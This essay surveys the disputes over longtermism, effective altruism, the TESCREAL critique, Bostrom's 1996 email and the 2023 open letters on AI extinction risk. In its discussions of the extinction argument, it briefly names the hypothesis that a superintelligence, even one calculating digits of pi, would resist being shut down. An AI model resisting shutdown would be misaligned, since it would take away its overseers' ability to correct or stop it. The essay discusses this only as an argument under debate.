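Torres's most damaging quotation comes from Beckstead's dissertation, where Beckstead writes that it now seems more plausible to him that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal.

The passage belongs to a discussion of what Beckstead calls ripple effects. Curing a blind child improves the child's life, but it also gives the parents more time and makes the child a more productive worker. These changes affect other people, who affect others in turn. Beckstead argues that if such effects continue for long enough, they could matter far more than the immediate benefit, and that this would overturn some ordinary judgements. He considers preventing animal suffering on factory farms less important than he used to, because he believes it does little to shape the far future.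 He also argues that saving a life in a richer country may have larger ripple effects than saving one in a poorer country, because richer countries have more innovation and more productive workers. He says that the two lives are about equally important by ordinary humanitarian standards.

Beckstead qualifies the claim. He uses "important" to refer only to good consequences for the world in general, and he sets aside questions of justice and special obligations. He also says that he doesn't have great confidence in his main thesis.

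Torres objects that many poor countries are poor partly because of colonialism, and adds that the ranking supports white supremacy. Torres uses the term as the legal scholar Frances Lee Ansley does, to mean a system in which White people control most power and resources, whether or not anyone intends it. On that definition, the charge is about what would happen if people acted on the ranking, so Beckstead's own attitudes are irrelevant.

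Effective altruists answered that saving a life costs far more in a rich country. A charity can save one with malaria nets for roughly $5,000, while US regulators are willing to impose costs of more than $10 million to prevent a single death. An American life would have to be about 2,000 times as important as one saved with nets before Beckstead's reasoning favored spending the money in the United States. This is a good answer about donations, but it fails where the cost is the same everywhere. In early 2021, for example, Beckstead's reasoning would have provided a reason to give a scarce dose of COVID-19 vaccine to a nurse in Switzerland rather than a nurse in Malawi.

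The factual premise is also weak, because present productivity is a poor guide to effects over millions of years. On the page before, Beckstead writes that nobody knows how far the ripple effects of ordinary actions reach, or whether they are good. His own examples of people with enormous and unpredictable influence include Jesus, who came from a poor province of the Roman Empire. The passage also illustrates what Quijano meant by coloniality, because it treats a ranking that conquest helped create as a neutral fact about whose survival matters more.

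### What an impartial standpoint leaves out

Amia Srinivasan, a philosopher at Oxford, had anticipated part of this criticism in "Stop the Robot Apocalypse" (2015), a review of MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*. She noted that some effective altruists had turned from global poverty to the danger of AI because they multiplied a tiny probability by an enormous number of future lives. Her main objection was that effective altruists ask what one more person with money or time should do, and so tend to treat the institutions that produce poverty as fixed and say little about debt, trade rules or the exploitation of labour.

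Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School in New York, criticised effective altruists in "Against 'Effective Altruism'" (2021) for trying to judge from a standpoint that belongs to nobody in particular and comparing quantities such as deaths prevented per dollar. She holds that people can recognise some harms only by engaging with a particular history and way of life. In her view, effective altruists would therefore miss the problem by replying that reforming institutions is fine if it works, and that a good calculation would include it.

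Before women named sexual harassment in the 1970s, for example, an employer's records would have shown some resignations but no harassment, so an impartial observer studying them would have found nothing to count. Crary concludes that adding institutions to the calculation doesn't solve the problem, because the observer's standpoint already determines which reforms look effective. Her argument resembles Haraway's attack on the "god trick".

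Crary later applied the argument to future generations in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, published in Radical Philosophy. She writes that longtermism diverts attention from current misery and leaves harmful social and economic structures unexamined. She argues that it has succeeded because it is compatible with the arrangements that produce the catastrophes longtermists warn about.

Crary is right that people can leave things out of a calculation because they never learned to see them. But impartial counting has also revealed harms that rich people overlooked, such as deaths from malaria. And nobody needs a special standpoint to see that everyone's death would be bad. Her argument is stronger on the question of what causes the danger. Someone who takes the AI industry for granted will look for ways to make its products safer, and may never ask why companies are racing to build them.

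### Side constraints, slavery and reasons that do not count lives

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill separate two claims: that effects on the far future matter most to how good an action is, and that they matter most to what people ought to do. Someone can accept the first and still hold that certain acts are wrong however good their results. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill accepts such "side constraints", including one against harming others, and adds that calculations that seem to justify harm are almost never correct in practice.

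How much this helps depends on how firm the constraints are. Many philosophers who believe in constraints think they give way when enough is at stake, so that someone might kill one innocent person to save a million. If expected lives count toward that threshold, Bostrom's numbers exceed almost any threshold philosophers propose. A longtermist therefore needs constraints that hold however large the numbers are, or a settled distrust of calculations that recommend harm. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. He had been one of the largest donors to longtermist causes. MacAskill condemned his conduct and pointed to what he had written about constraints. People dispute how far Bankman-Fried's ethics explain his crimes, but MacAskill's endorsement of constraints did not ensure that donors would observe them.

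Rules against harming people also don't prevent neglect. A foundation that moves its money from malaria nets to AI safety breaks no such rule, but some people the nets would have saved may die.

MacAskill addresses colonial history more directly in his account of slavery. He argues that abolition was not inevitable, because it depended on a campaign started by a few Quakers, and that slavery might otherwise have lasted into the industrial age. His larger fear is "lock-in", in which one set of values becomes permanent. He thinks AGI could let those in power entrench their values indefinitely, and he treats colonial conquest as a precedent because empires spread their own values and destroyed other cultures.

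This gives longtermists a reason to share the critics' concern about the loss of languages and ways of life. But MacAskill uses slavery and colonialism mainly as lessons about the future. Descendants of enslaved people may want to know what others owe them now, and a longtermist calculation addresses that question only to the extent that reparations would affect the long run.

Ord gives several reasons for preventing extinction that do not require counting future people. One is the loss of everyone alive. Another, which he takes from Edmund Burke, is that each generation inherits the work of the dead and has a duty to pass it on. He also argues that a species that gambles with its own survival lacks prudence and patience, and that humans may be the only beings in the universe able to understand it. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes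 a related view, that humanity is itself valuable and that people have reason to conserve it.

Only the first of these reasons grows stronger with the size of the population, so the others do not support the claim that a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction outweighs a famine. But they do raise the question of whose past counts. If the dead can leave duties to the living, so can the ancestors of conquered peoples, who might put the return of land or the revival of a language ahead of settling other planets.

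### Errors inside the calculation

In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad criticizes longtermists' calculations rather than their ethics, arguing that they have inflated the value of reducing risk. Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives assumes that an action reduces the total risk over the next billion years, or ten million centuries. Even a tiny reduction in that total requires almost every future century to be extremely safe. For humanity to have a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long, the risk in an average century must be below about two in a million, but Bostrom reports typical estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for this century alone.

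People alive now are more likely to affect the risk in their own century. Suppose that every century has the same risk r, and that each century humanity survives has value v. The expected value of the future is:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20 per cent, the total is worth four centuries. Eliminating this century's risk, but not that of later centuries, raises it to v/r, or five centuries. The gain is one century whatever r is. On Bostrom's assumptions, a century contains a billion lives. With a constant risk of 20 per cent, reducing this century's risk by one in a hundred million would save about 50 lives on average, compared with his 100 million.

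Longtermists usually answer that the risk will not stay constant. Ord thinks this is an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk could fall very low. If it does, the estimated benefits are enormous again. As Torres points out in the Current Affairs essay, Bostrom and Tallinn expect a well-designed superintelligence to remove or reduce many other dangers. The case for astronomical benefits therefore depends on optimism about every century after this one, and people who think the world will remain dangerous have much less reason to accept it.

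The arithmetic also makes a minuscule chance of an enormous benefit equal to a certainty of a smaller one. Beckstead shows that if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, beats every finite one. He calls this "fanaticism" and admits he has no solution to the paradox it creates.

### Counting only the living

Some people in the movement concluded that they could make their case without longtermism. In April 2022 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that if AI may kill everyone within a few decades, people have enough reason to care for their own sake and their families'. His argument relies only on the lives of people alive today. Cold Takes' *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented* discusses whether preventing extinction is more like saving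 those 8 billion lives or 625 quadrillion, one estimate of how many people could ever be born.

Suppose that AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction within a decade. With 8 billion people alive today, that is 800 million expected deaths, compared with about 600 million deaths from all causes in a decade at present rates.

A donor cannot decide where to give from expected deaths alone, because some dangers are easier to reduce than others. At $5,000 a life, a billion dollars' worth of malaria nets saves about 200,000 people. If only people alive today count, a billion dollars spent on AI safety does as much good if it reduces the chance of extinction by one in 40,000. If Bostrom's 10^16 future lives count too, a reduction of one in 50 billion is enough. Nobody can measure either reduction, but a useful safety technique could plausibly achieve the first, which would cut a 10 per cent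 risk by only one part in 4,000.

This argument avoids the objections to counting people who may never exist. It does not depend on minds on computers, Bostrom's idea of human potential or Beckstead's ripple effects. It also leads to different priorities. Bostrom quotes Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than that between peace and the first war. If only the living count, the first war is 99 per cent as bad as the second. A refuge for a hundred survivors, like the one Hanson imagined, then has little value, and preventing disasters that kill many people without ending humanity becomes much more important.

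The worry about atrocities remains even if only the living count. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths among them, so Häggström's president has no reason to destroy Germany. But a 10 per cent chance amounts to 800 million, about ten times Germany's population, and only a constraint against killing innocent people would rule out the attack. Crary's objection also still applies, since someone who counts only the living can still take existing institutions for granted.

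Other disputes now depend on the probability. If 10 per cent is right, almost any ethical view makes AI an emergency, so critics have to explain why the number is too high. They can use Müller and Cannon's doubts about the concept of intelligence, or ask why one system would have every ability it needs to overpower humanity. They can also ask who made the estimate. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on other questions, put it at 0.38 per cent. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap. Both groups turned out to have underestimated how quickly AI would improve, but that doesn't show which extinction estimate is closer.

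A catastrophe in 2090 would mostly kill people who are not yet born, because most people alive today will have died of something else by then. Torres holds that people matter equally whenever they live, and so would count those deaths, but refuses to count a life that never begins as a comparable loss.

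## The charge of eugenics: the TESCREAL argument and its critics, 2023–2025

Torres's essays of 2021 attacked longtermism on ethical grounds. Two years later, Torres and Timnit Gebru added a historical charge, that longtermism and six related movements grew out of eugenics. Gebru studies algorithmic bias and founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation from 2023, the two explain that they were writing a paper about the people behind the pursuit of AGI and kept having to list the same affiliations. Bostrom alone was a transhumanist, had taken part in the Extropian movement, had helped to found longtermism and had close ties to Rationalists and effective altruists. To save space, they made an acronym, TESCREAL, from the names of seven movements:

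- Transhumanists want people to use technology to enhance their bodies and minds far beyond present human limits.
- Extropians formed the first organised group of modern transhumanists, in 1988, and added libertarian politics and a belief in unlimited growth.
- Singularitarians expect AI to improve itself until it far surpasses humans and transforms the world.
- Cosmists, in the modern sense, want humans to merge with machines, settle space and re-engineer the universe.
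- Rationalists are a community that grew up around the blog LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. They try to reason better, and many of them worry about AI.

The last three letters stand for effective altruism and longtermism.

### The argument in five steps

Gebru and Torres published the finished paper, "The TESCREAL Bundle", in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They argue as follows:

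1. The seven movements share people, funders and ideas closely enough to count as one bundle.
2. The bundle descends from the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century.
3. People from the bundle made AGI a goal of the AI industry and paid for much of the early work.
4. The prejudices of the old eugenicists, such as racism, sexism and ableism (prejudice against disabled people), remain widespread among those trying to build AGI.
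5. The pursuit of AGI therefore harms marginalised groups and concentrates power, while its promoters talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to escape accountability.

Gebru and Torres do not accuse everyone in the field. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a reader's guide to their paper, notes that many AI researchers have never heard of the TESCREAL movements.

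People who call the fear of AI "eugenics" may mean that its intellectual ancestors were eugenicists, that the people who hold it today are prejudiced, or that it is false. Old essays and membership lists can establish ancestry, but evidence of present prejudice has to come from what people now say and do. Neither kind of evidence can show that the fear is false, because whether a superintelligence would resist shutdown depends on how it would work, not on what its critics or builders believe.

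### Shared people and shared money

The personal links are strongest in the early history of the AI companies. Shane Legg suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to Ben Goertzel, the leading modern cosmist, who co-edited the first book on the subject. In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. According to Globaia, Hassabis secured money from the investor Peter Thiel at Thiel's California mansion after that year's Singularity Summit. Thiel also gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Open Philanthropy, a large effective altruist funder, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding in 2021, including $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies.

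These sums help explain how the companies started, but they explain less about how the companies grew. Microsoft's reported investment of $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023 was more than 300 times Open Philanthropy's grant. Microsoft had a commercial reason to invest, regardless of any beliefs about a posthuman future, because OpenAI's product had gained 100 million users in two months. Some of the financial links are also weak. Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy under Elon Musk's company xAI, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose director advises xAI.

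People can also take money from the same donor without sharing a philosophy. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for a magazine close to effective altruism, accepts that the concept usefully describes assumptions behind many Silicon Valley arguments. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks any delay will lead to deaths, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will shape much of the future, and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech.

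Brennan objects that Torres infers shared beliefs from such shared assumptions. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman, or may give a fifth of their salary to buy malaria nets. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, joked that he had never met a cosmist but was apparently great friends with them.

The paper's caveats answer part of this complaint, but Gebru and Torres did not always observe them elsewhere. Torres has called the bundle "kind of a cohesive entity". In May 2023, People of Color in Tech (2023) quoted a tweet in which Gebru said that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, had "FULLY" aligned himself with it. Her reasons were that he had written about "rogue AI" and prominently cited people like Bostrom. By this test, anyone who takes the extinction argument seriously enough to cite its best-known author belongs to the bundle, so it would be circular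 to present belief in AI risk as a finding about the bundle's members.

The idea of a bundle describes Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel well in the 1990s and 2000s, when a few hundred people read the same mailing lists. Tens of thousands of people have since joined one of the movements, often for reasons unrelated to the other movements, and the idea describes them less well.

### Descent from eugenics

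Gebru and Torres's best evidence of descent from eugenics is Julian Huxley, the British biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay. Huxley wrote that the human species could transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity". He was also a committed eugenicist, and remained one after the Second World War. According to Seen & Unseen, he became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959, two years after the essay, and served until 1962.

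Torres distinguishes two waves of eugenics. In the first, governments and campaigners tried to change who had children, as Virginia did when it sterilised Carrie Buck. The second began with genetic engineering in the 1970s and relies on technology that could alter a person directly or within one generation. Its supporters leave the decision to individuals. Some philosophers call this "liberal eugenics", a name Nicholas Agar adopted in the 1990s for a position he defended.

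Writers disagree about whether replacing compulsion with choice removes the moral problem. Torres thinks a liberal programme would restrict freedom in practice. This could happen if parents who would rather not select their embryos felt they had to because most of their child's future classmates might come from selected ones. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Transhumanism is Eugenics for Educated White Liberals* (2023) goes further and claims that eliminating mental disabilities means eliminating the people who have them. That is true of embryo selection, which determines who is born, but not of treatments that improve a living person's memory, which transhumanists also favour.

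The sociologist James Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied to the historical charge in 2023. They called TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory and objected that it lumps together philosophies whose principles contradict each other. The Extropians, for example, trusted free markets, while Hughes, a former director of the World Transhumanist Association, argued in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) that governments should regulate enhancement technologies and make them available to everyone. In the 1920s, decades before Silicon Valley existed, two British Marxists, J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, were imagining artificial wombs and settlements in space.

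This is a good answer to anyone who thinks transhumanism is right-wing by nature, but it does not refute the claim that transhumanism descends from eugenics, because many people on the left were eugenicists too. Huxley and Haldane signed a 1939 manifesto by geneticists that called for improving humanity's genetic stock. The signatories also rejected race prejudice, and held that nobody could compare people's genetic worth until everyone had roughly equal opportunities. Eugenics was therefore more varied than Gebru and Torres suggest, and a movement could inherit its ambition to improve humanity without its racism.

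The link to eugenics is also weaker for the later movements in the acronym. Effective altruism owes most to utilitarianism, which Jeremy Bentham developed in the eighteenth century, and to Peter Singer's 1972 essay on famine relief. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote in 1874 that the time at which people live does not affect the value of their happiness, a central idea of longtermism. The word "eugenics" was not coined until 1883. Torres replies that Singer also co-wrote *Should the Baby Live?* (1985), which defended ending the lives of some severely disabled newborns. Many disabled people regard that view as a threat to them. It is evidence of the attitude toward disability of effective altruism's most important teacher, though he reached it from utilitarian premises and not from a wish to improve the human stock.

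### Bostrom's email and the question of present attitudes

In 1996 Bostrom, then a graduate student in London, wrote to the Extropians' mailing list about how to express offensive opinions. As an example, he stated in crude words that Black people are less intelligent than White people, and said he thought it was true. He then used a racial slur to show how he expected most people to hear the statement. Torres's Truthdig article *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* quotes his conclusion that such bluntness would please him and many others on the list but might be "a less effective strategy" with outsiders.

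Bostrom published an apology for the email in January 2023, after hearing that someone was searching the list's archive. He called the email disgusting and said it did not represent his views, either now or when he wrote it. On whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups, he wrote that he would leave the question to others because it was not his area of expertise. He denied supporting eugenics in the usual sense, but said he favoured some practices that bioethicists sometimes call eugenics, such as letting parents who use IVF screen their embryos.

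Bostrom's apology is hard to reconcile with the email. In 1996 he said he believed the statement, but in 2023 he said the email had not represented his views even then. Critics also noticed that he declined to reject a genetic explanation. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned the email within days, while some people on the movement's forum defended him. The University of Oxford investigated and told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere.

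A private message from a young man in 1996 is weak evidence of what a movement believes thirty years later. His remark about the list's readers adds some evidence, because it suggests that he expected them to agree. Other messages from that year support that expectation. Globaia reports that leading figures on the list ranked races by intelligence, and that some members worried about journalists calling transhumanists racists or neo-Nazis.

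Gebru and Torres also point to "dysgenic pressures", which Bostrom listed among existential risks in his 2002 paper. The phrase refers to the fear that less intelligent people will have more children and lower average intelligence. Eugenicists had the same fear a century earlier, but Bostrom gave reasons not to worry. He wrote that average IQ scores had been rising, and that natural selection works so slowly that genetic engineering or some other development would make the issue irrelevant first. He still shared Galton's assumption that intelligence is the trait to watch.

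More recent evidence comes from Carla Cremer, who reported that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested a measure called PELTIV, for "potential expected long-term instrumental value". According to Globaia's summary, a person with an average IQ of 100 lost points, because the scale rewarded only scores above 120. People working on AI could earn the highest values, and people working on poverty or climate change got low ones. This was only a trial, at one organisation within a wider movement. But whoever designed the measure ranked people's value to the future partly by IQ, which is a closer parallel to Terman's use of testing than anything in the Extropian archive.

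This evidence shows that some influential people held such attitudes and that some of their colleagues tolerated them. To show that the attitudes are widespread, someone would have to survey a large sample of AI safety researchers about race, disability and inherited ability, and compare their answers with those of other computer scientists. Quotations from leaders cannot show this, because anyone who searches decades of posts by thousands of people will find some that are repellent.

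Another difficulty with the last step of the argument is that prejudice may not have caused the harms. Gebru and Torres cite the Kenyans who labelled violent text for OpenAI, but Facebook's moderators at the same contractor suffered similar injuries. Low wages and weak labour protection explain both cases without any reference to belief in AGI. A better example for Gebru and Torres is Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, because the belief in one system that can do everything harmed it directly. Its chief technology officer said that investors walked away because they thought models from OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete, although those models performed poorly in these languages.

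### Thought experiments and plans

Torres also thinks the movements' favourite thought experiments reveal a dangerous way of thinking. Yudkowsky once asked whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for an unimaginably large number of people to each get a speck of dust in the eye. He argued that the dust specks were worse, because the tiny discomforts add up to more suffering than the torture. Torres regards this as the reasoning of people who treat emotion as an enemy of clear thought.

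Brennan replies that academic ethics is full of repugnant puzzles, such as whether to save one child or ten embryos from a fire, and that philosophers use them to test where principles fail. Some involve impossible situations, such as having access to more people than there are atoms in the universe. When an argument concludes that a minuscule chance of preventing extinction could justify killing people, longtermist philosophers mostly treat that conclusion as a paradox to solve, as Beckstead does with fanaticism.

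Brennan then concedes that effective altruists are dangerous because they act on some of their conclusions, whereas professors of ethics usually ignore their own. Members joke about "getting off the crazy train", meaning that they stop following an argument before it leads them to genocide. According to Brennan, they become uncomfortable when anyone asks how they decided where to stop.

### What ancestry can refute

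Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Galton, for example, introduced correlation and regression, and his followers Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, both eugenicists, developed much of the rest of statistics. Researchers in AI ethics now use these methods to show that a lending program discriminates against Black applicants, and they are right to do so, because the inventor's purpose doesn't affect whether a regression is sound. Likewise, the argument that a machine calculating digits of pi would have a reason to resist shutdown is sound or unsound regardless of where it came from.

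Gebru and Torres's central question is why so many people treat building AGI as an obvious goal. They do not commit the fallacy in asking it, because a question about motives calls for a historical answer. Others have used that answer to support a more ambitious claim. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), a survey of the quarrel between AI ethics and AI alignment, reports that some ethics researchers think these ideologies undermine the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Critics can use history to support the moral part of that charge, since a government choosing members of an advisory board may reasonably ask what the candidates think of disabled people, but they need to show an error in the argument to support the intellectual part.

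The origins of an argument matter to people who cannot check it themselves and have to rely on experts. If twenty forecasters each put the risk at 10 per cent, but all learned to think about AI from the same blog, their agreement is much weaker evidence than twenty independent estimates would be. Outsiders therefore have a reason to look for estimates from people with other backgrounds. The forecasters' shared background doesn't show that 10 per cent is too high, because a group with shared assumptions can underestimate a danger as easily as exaggerate it.

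Brennan gives two inconsistent accounts of the disagreement between Torres and longtermists. In the first, they disagree about facts, and anyone who thought AI might kill everyone within thirty years would worry about AI more than about climate change. Brennan later writes that the disagreement is "entirely and exclusively about what the utopia ought to look like". The first account fits the dispute about extinction, and the second fits the dispute about space settlement and digital minds. Someone could easily agree with longtermists in the first dispute and with Torres in the second.

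### Doom and utopia as two sides of one project

Gebru and Torres describe people in the TESCREAL bundle as racing to build AGI, but some people in the bundle want to stop it. They answer that hopes of paradise and fears of doom belong to the same view, in which utopia is the prize for building AGI and doom is the reason only the right people can be trusted to build it. Torres says that those who want to build AGI and those who want to stop it imagine the same future of digital minds and space colonies, and differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everyone first.

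The history of the companies offers some support for this argument. Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000 to bring superintelligence about and came to fear it only later. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called doom the default outcome but still looked forward to a machine with the right goals. Musk signed an open letter asking for a pause in March 2023 and founded xAI within months. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety, likewise holds that fear of apocalypse "animates their quest to develop it first".

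Fear of AGI can lead people to build it, but only on certain assumptions. Suppose a company's founders believe that AGI will arrive whatever they do. They put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent if they build it first and at 30 per cent if a careless rival does. On those numbers, they reduce the danger by racing. The reasoning fails if governments could stop everyone from building AGI, or if the founders are no more careful than their rivals. Critics have good reason to press both points, since founders have an interest in believing that governments can't stop everyone and that they are more careful than their rivals.

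Racing to build AGI makes no sense to people who, like Yudkowsky, expect it to kill everyone no matter who builds it. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite halt, and has said that an international treaty should allow military strikes on data centres that break it. He and Nate Soares repeated the demand in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The people most afraid of AGI are its strongest opponents, which counts against the claim that fear of doom is simply another way of promoting it. Brennan adds that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, so on this question Torres is closer to Yudkowsky than either is to OpenAI.

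Gebru and Torres can reply that Yudkowsky still hopes for a transhuman future. He does, and that matters to anyone who objects to that future. But a ban would close the same laboratories whatever its supporters' long-term hopes were.

Geraci's comparison with religious prophecy has a similar problem. According to a Social Science Research Council essay, many stories about AI require a period of upheaval before paradise. This fits writers such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to merge with machines. But Yudkowsky's catastrophe leaves no survivors, so for him it is an alternative to utopia rather than a stage on the way there.

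### Building systems that engineers can test

Gebru and Torres end by urging researchers to give up on AGI and work on defined tasks, for which engineers can develop safety procedures. This recommendation does not depend on the history of eugenics. In the abstract, as reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, they argue that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application by standard methods, but that an undefined system "cannot be appropriately tested for safety".

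A program that detects disease in cassava leaves, for instance, has a clear purpose. Its makers can photograph plants in the regions where farmers will use it, count how many diseased ones it misses and decide whether that number is acceptable. Meta released Galactica, a language model, in November 2022 and said it could summarise academic papers and solve mathematical problems, among other things. Users soon got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days. Because nobody had defined what Galactica was for, nobody could have written a complete list of tests for it in advance.

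Engineers can still test a general system for particular dangers, such as whether it can break into a computer network. Failed tests are informative, but engineers learn little from a passed test about tasks nobody tried, so testing answers only part of the objection. A defined purpose also doesn't make a system harmless. A program for selecting bombing targets might do well on every test its makers set without making the people who live near those targets any safer.

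The recommendation is the strongest part of the paper, partly because people who dispute the rest can accept it. A safety researcher who thinks nobody knows how to control a superintelligence also has reason to prefer tools with narrow uses.

### The term since 2025

In 2023, Gebru and Torres considered adding letters to the TESCREAL acronym for "effective accelerationism", a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. They have since applied the term to Donald Trump's 2024 campaign and second presidency, mainly because of his alliance with Musk. In 2026 the philosopher Seth Lazar called the concept "highly polemical" and said it left out many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that what counts as polemical depends on who is judging.

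*Whose Safety?* revises the argument by combining it with Sylvia Wynter's account of "Man". It argues that promises to liberate all of humanity rest on a conception of the human that excludes Black people. This shifts attention from the ancestors of AI safety to its intended beneficiaries, and raises the question, which researchers could study, of whose injuries safety teams test for. The argument is more persuasive about utopias than about extinction, because a measure that kept everyone alive would keep Black people alive too, whatever its designers meant by "humanity".

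*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) uses longtermism to explain both the warnings of existential risk and the promises of a transformed civilisation. In his 2023 manifesto, Andreessen claims that slowing AI would cause deaths, and the paper treats this claim as a longtermist obligation. But the deaths he has in mind are from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, which mostly threaten people alive today or soon to be born, so his argument doesn't depend on the distant future. The manifesto also lists "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas he regards as the enemy.

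## The open letters of 2023 and the claim that extinction talk distracts

Until 2023, people who feared extinction by AI and people who studied its present harms argued mostly in journals and on specialist websites. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave both groups a much larger audience. In the spring of 2023, two public warnings and an angry reply to the first brought their quarrel into the news.

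### Two warnings and a reply

The first warning was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technologies. The letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It also called for independent audits, new regulators, watermarks on synthetic media, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue during the pause.

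The letter had more than 27,000 signatures by early May. Bengio, Russell, Musk and Häggström signed it, as did Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Some early signatures were fake, including Chinese president Xi Jinping's, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

The letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), which described large language models as stitching together plausible text without understanding it. Four of its authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied through Gebru's DAIR Institute on 31 March 2023. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks, but thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" overshadowed these proposals. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model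 designs, and to be accountable for what the models produce. They also wanted a say for the people AI affects most, such as migrants at automated borders and workers traumatised by filtering its output. Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

The four overstated their case when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing. The letter raises propaganda and lost jobs, and the liability for harm it calls for would help people whom AI systems injure today. But it doesn't mention data workers, or artists whose work companies had used without permission. Another footnote in the letter gave eugenics as an example of a technology with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society had paused. The four rightly objected to the word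 "potentially", since eugenics had done actual harm, including Virginia's sterilisation of Carrie Buck.

The second warning, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, came on 30 May. In a single sentence, its signatories called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". They asked for no particular policy. The Center, a nonprofit in San Francisco, wanted to make it easier for experts to admit to such fears in public. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The executives' involvement made many critics suspicious.

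The climate campaigner Bill McKibben also signed. When a journalist asked whether he was drawing attention away from global warming, he said he hoped that people "might actually address one of these challenges in timely fashion", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told critics that societies can manage several risks at once. CNN (2023) quoted him as calling it reckless either to attend only to present harms or to ignore them.

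### What the distraction claim asserts

The distraction claim is that talk of extinction draws attention, money or regulation away from harms AI is already causing. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo made a version of it in *Nature* in 2016, and Singh and Vale repeated it in 2021. In June 2023, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They argued that such talk encourages countries to race for AI and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about regulation. Critics made the claim again in September 2026, after a new round of warnings.

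*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, defends the basic risk management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The principle is sound, but it does not answer the distraction claim, because attention to a danger that deserves it can still come at the expense of something else.

Extinction talk could displace other concerns in people's minds, in the news, in research budgets or in legislation. Each possibility needs its own evidence. For example, voters might keep worrying about discrimination while ministers who had heard mainly from AI executives did nothing about it.

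### Public concern

The best evidence concerns what ordinary people worry about. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice, and the samples were balanced by gender and political ideology.

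Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about its immediate risks, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

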